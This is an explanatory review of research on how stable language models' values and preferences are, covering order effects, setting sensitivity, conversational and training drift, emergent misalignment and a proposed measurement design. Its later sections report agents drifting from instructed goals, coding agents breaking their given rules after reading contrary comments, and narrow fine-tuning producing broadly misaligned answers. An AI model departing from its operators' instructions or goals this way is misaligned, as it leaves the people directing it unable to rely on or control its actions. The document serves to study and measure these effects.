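In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' scores on a questionnaire correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. People are less consistent, because their moods and memories affect their answers. But the models' consistent descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

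The conditions of a test can also make a model look steadier than it is. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it gives nearly the same answers every time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that this may be the least representative way to run a model, since people usually use higher temperatures.

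A stricter test changes things about the question that shouldn't matter. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models 960 prompts each. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. The researchers swapped the order of the options and changed their labels from a and b to x and y. When the prompt set no deadline, some models chose mainly by position:

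| Model | Chose the later reward when it came second | Chose the later reward when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was presented second. It chose the later reward 55% of the time, averaged over both orders, but this is weak evidence that it prefers to wait. Opus 4.7, by contrast, did favour the later reward.

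The small Qwen model's seemingly firm preference for waiting also did not hold when the prompt added a deadline. When the deadline was two years, only the six-month option could meet it, yet the model chose the ten-year option half the time. It chose whichever option came first, so swapping the order changed its answer in every pair. The options' labels made almost no difference. A model can therefore pass an order test on one version of a question and fail it on another.

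Inferred values also depend on how they are measured. Psychologists describe impatience with a number k, where a delayed reward is worth its face value divided by (1 + k × days of delay). On a standard questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 now to the model and about $43 to a person. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues then raised or lowered the later reward until the model changed its answer, the median k was 0.018, which makes the same $100 worth about $36. The model was therefore more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient by the second method, though the human figure comes only from the questionnaire.

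### Changing the setting

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed when they translated the questions or added typing errors. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with those from asking the question alone. The models reasoned briefly within the setting before answering A or B.

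In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how cool their people are and how democratic they are. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting significantly shifted the choices in 22 of 60 tests, or 37%. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, or 10%. Changing the sampling temperature did so in 8 of 150, or about 5%, which is the rate chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

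The other experiment fitted rankings to 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. These figures are compatible. If every outcome in a list of 50 swapped places with its neighbour, all 50 would change rank, but the correlation would still be 0.998. Nuclear war ranked as worse than a small debt in every setting, but the rankings differed on closer cases, including some that matter a good deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing the death of one person for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and bare-question settings.

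Exchange rates varied more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of their utilities across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this is probably noise, because the largest of five noisy measurements will exceed the smallest even when the true value is the same, and a ratio can change sharply when its denominator is close to zero. Even so, claims such as that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life need to include the setting in which the model answered.

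Other studies have found more stability. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which qualities they would favour in an update, and varied the question. Only 26 of 384 comparisons changed significantly, and 16 of those depended on whether the update was for the model itself or for another assistant. Gemma4-31B, for example, scored satisfaction with what one is at 8.1 for itself and 41.9 for another assistant. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), no model's political score moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale over four stages of role-play. That is small on the full scale, but less so given that seven of the eight models were within 20 points of one another to begin with.

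These studies changed less about the task than Trhlik and colleagues did, which may explain the difference. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' preferences across answer lengths and fields of use, and also concluded that results from short survey questions may not transfer.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that newer and larger models give more decisive moral judgements than older ones, which often divided their answers between the options. But a decisive model can still change its answer from one setting to another, so more capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, the smallest was the least sensitive to the setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive.

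### Long conversations and tasks

A model's answers can also change during a single conversation. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told models at the first turn how strongly to express a value such as benevolence, and the effect faded over 100 turns. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that some models steered by instructions moved back towards the value they had favoured before. Even without steering, models expressed their values most strongly in the first reply and more mildly later. An auditor who reads only first replies will therefore tend to overestimate how strongly a model expresses a value in ordinary use.

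This fading need not continue indefinitely. According to *Drift No More?* (2025), models' drift from a user's instructions levels off, and reminders lower the level at which it settles. Suppose each turn adds one point of drift and the model corrects a fifth of its accumulated drift. Drift would stop growing at five points, because the model would then correct one point per turn. If reminders led the model to correct half its drift, it would settle at two points.

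Long tasks put more pressure on an agent's goals. Rauno Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), defined goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions, and found some drift in every agent they tested.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others urged it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as

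0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in green ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models stayed at about zero.

The researchers then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal of maximising profit. Several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a harder version, where the agent first had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, only GPT-5.1 always recovered. Part of this drift looks like inertia, since the other models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they had inherited. Even so, a charity that audited an agent starting from scratch would not know how it behaves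 when it takes over another agent's unfinished work.

An agent can drift from its instructions without changing its values, and the drift may even reveal a value that stays the same. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. Some rules put speed or convenience ahead of security, and others did the reverse. The code included comments with arguments against whichever rule the agent had. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task the model was breaking the rule in every run. The model hardly ever broke the rule when it favoured security.

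Saebo and colleagues infer that the model values security more than speed. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the agent acted on the preference when it wrote code. But the inference assumes that the comments on each side were equally persuasive. One rule favoured using raw data, and a comment against it was a notice about privacy law that warned of heavy fines. A sensible employee might break the rule after reading that notice, whatever their views on privacy. The agents also broke some rules when there were no comments, and a second check found no sign that they had planned to, so these may have been mistakes. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. Grok Code Fast 1 gave way to arguments against protecting privacy.

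### Further training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models changed during post-training. The test had 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic (here, immigration), oppose it or stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues averaged these estimates for each topic, and they treat the three averages as the model's value on that topic.

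They used two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the share of answers taking a given stance at the end of a training stage minus the share at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within its margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If neutral answers on immigration rise from 30% to 68% over a stage of 10,000 steps, and come within the margin of their peak after 900 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 0.09.

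Drift magnitude compares only the first and last values, so a share that rises and then returns to where it began counts as unchanged. Drift time depends on the margin of error, so noisier measurements make a change seem to happen earlier.

Llama-3-3B had this magnitude and drift time on immigration when trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. When it was trained on Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions and answers, its neutral share barely moved and its support rose by 0.15. The difference reflects the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People normally use both datasets to train models to follow instructions, not to shape their opinions.

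The next stage, preference optimisation, changed the models' stances much less with two standard datasets. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for some topics but an understatement for others. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

They explain the mostly small changes by the data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in style, so they give the model little reason to change sides. To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, three training methods had very different effects on Llama-3-3B's support for immigration:

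- Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, produced a drift of 0.53.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the chosen answer leads by a set margin, produced a drift of 0.15.
- Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and penalises departures from the starting model, produced none.

The third method also allowed larger changes when its penalty was weaker. So even someone who had read all the preference data could not have predicted the model's final stance without knowing the method and its settings.

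Stances are a limited measure of values, however. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers' own in 92% of a sample, so the labels are probably not the main problem. But a model that learns to say "there are many views on this" may only have picked up a cautious style, especially as the WildChat answers came from a chatbot known for hedging. Some of the early drift could also come from learning to answer at all, because a model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question without answering it. Nobody checked whether a model with a new stance on immigration would act differently.

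### Narrow training with wide effects

WildChat and Alpaca cover many subjects, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that training on one narrow subject, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data similarly raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. An audit done before that training would have been badly out of date afterwards.

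It is unclear how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was usually worse in larger models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but also cites evidence that scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold for misalignment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in measurement.

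The narrow training may strengthen something the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before the training. Removing these directions throughout the training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none. A model that had not been through the narrow training also gave misaligned answers when the directions were added to it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

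Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. The success of inoculation prompting, where a line in the prompt makes the bad conduct acceptable, fits the idea that implied intentions matter. These explanations could all be partly right. If pre-existing traces do predict the result, an auditor may be able to warn that a value is fragile while the model still behaves well.

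### Successive versions of a product

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues note in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that developers often update commercial models without telling users, while most studies of bias test a single version once. A few researchers have repeated the same questions. Euronews (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked several versions of ChatGPT the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times each. The answers moved to the right but remained on the libertarian left. In *Changing Tunes*, researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The models stayed generally neutral, with a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases.

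*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares change over time with the differences between models. It measures drift as the average absolute difference between a model's scores for the same item a given number of days apart. After 25 days, the drift for Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus was 0.46 to 0.62 points on the presidential actions. Their scores differed from other models' scores on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points, though the two Opus settings were closer to each other. So most models' scores changed less over 25 days than they differed from other models' scores. Mistral's drift reached about 1.0, mostly because its system changed once during the month.

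Some findings about a model hold up better than others when its behavior changes. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), models decided whether to give to a partner. Among models with no information about the partner, the rate of giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. But a report about the current partner still made models give less. An auditor might therefore expect a ranking, such as "prefers malaria prevention to museums", to outlast a ratio, such as "values malaria prevention ten times as much as museums", though both would need checking after an update.

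### No value, or a value that depends on the setting

Answers may be unstable because the model has no underlying value for the questions to reveal. *From Prompts to Constructs* suggests that personality tests of language models may be "prompt archaeology", which uncovers the features of a prompt that trigger certain patterns of text. Sonnet 4.6's choices between sooner and later rewards fit this description, because its preference mostly disappeared when the order of the options changed.

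The other explanation is that the model has values, but different ones influence its responses most in different settings. People are like this to some extent. White's academic, who was first glad and later sorry that she had stayed late to finish her article, cared about both her work and her family.

Trhlik and colleagues' results fit this second explanation better than the first, if having no value means answering more or less at random. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries in the Global North higher when answering a bare question. Random answers would not have shifted in the same direction in all five models.

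A regular shift still doesn't prove that a model values different things in different settings. A model that had only learned how video scripts usually sound could show the same shift. Or its preferences might stay fixed while its guess about what the user wants changes, as a ghostwriter's opinions stay the same from one client to the next. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in this guess. The distinction may not matter much to the charity as long as the model's advice to donors is predictable, but it matters more if the charity wants to know what the model will do when nobody has shown what they want.

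### A test that could separate them

A study could distinguish these explanations by measuring the same preferences repeatedly and varying one thing at a time:

1. Choose 100 pairs of outcomes and several settings, such as advising a donor, writing a news article and answering a bare question.
2. In each setting, ask about every pair in ten different wordings and in both orders, starting a new conversation each time.
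3. For each pair, record how much more often the model picks the first outcome in one setting than in another.
4. Repeat all this with ten new wordings, using the same version of the model.

Researchers need to present the options in both orders, because a model that always picks the second option would give consistent answers that look like a preference. The model version matters too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that chat websites often don't let researchers fix the version and may carry over memories of earlier conversations.

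The two rounds give two lists of differences between settings. If the wordings affect each round independently and by similar amounts, the expected correlation between the lists is

r = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the real differences between settings and e is the spread of the noise from wording and chance. If s is 20 percentage points and e is 10, r is 400/500 = 0.8. If the settings make no real difference, r is 0.

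A correlation near zero could mean either that the model has no preferences or that it has the same ones everywhere. To find out which, the researchers would average each pair's results over all the settings and see whether those averages repeat. If they do, the model has a preference that doesn't depend on the setting. If neither the averages nor the differences between settings repeat, the model probably has no preferences, at least about those outcomes.

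If the differences repeat, the researchers should check whether the model is guessing what the user wants. They could tell it in some prompts that the user has no view, and in others that the user favours one outcome. If the differences between settings disappear once the model has the same information about the user in each, its guesses probably caused them. The researchers should also give the model real decisions in each setting, such as which of two tasks to do first, to see whether its behaviour changes along with its answers.

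Trhlik and colleagues' study already has some of these features, including both orders and repeated questions, but they tested rewording on only one model and didn't compare the answers with real decisions. The same design would work for long tasks. Researchers could copy a conversation at the beginning, middle and end of a task and ask the questions in the copies, so that they would not disturb the task itself.

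To see the effect of further training, they could run the whole test before and after an update. If the averages stay the same but the differences between settings change, the charity could still rely on the model's general preference for malaria prevention, but it would have to recheck how the model talks to donors.
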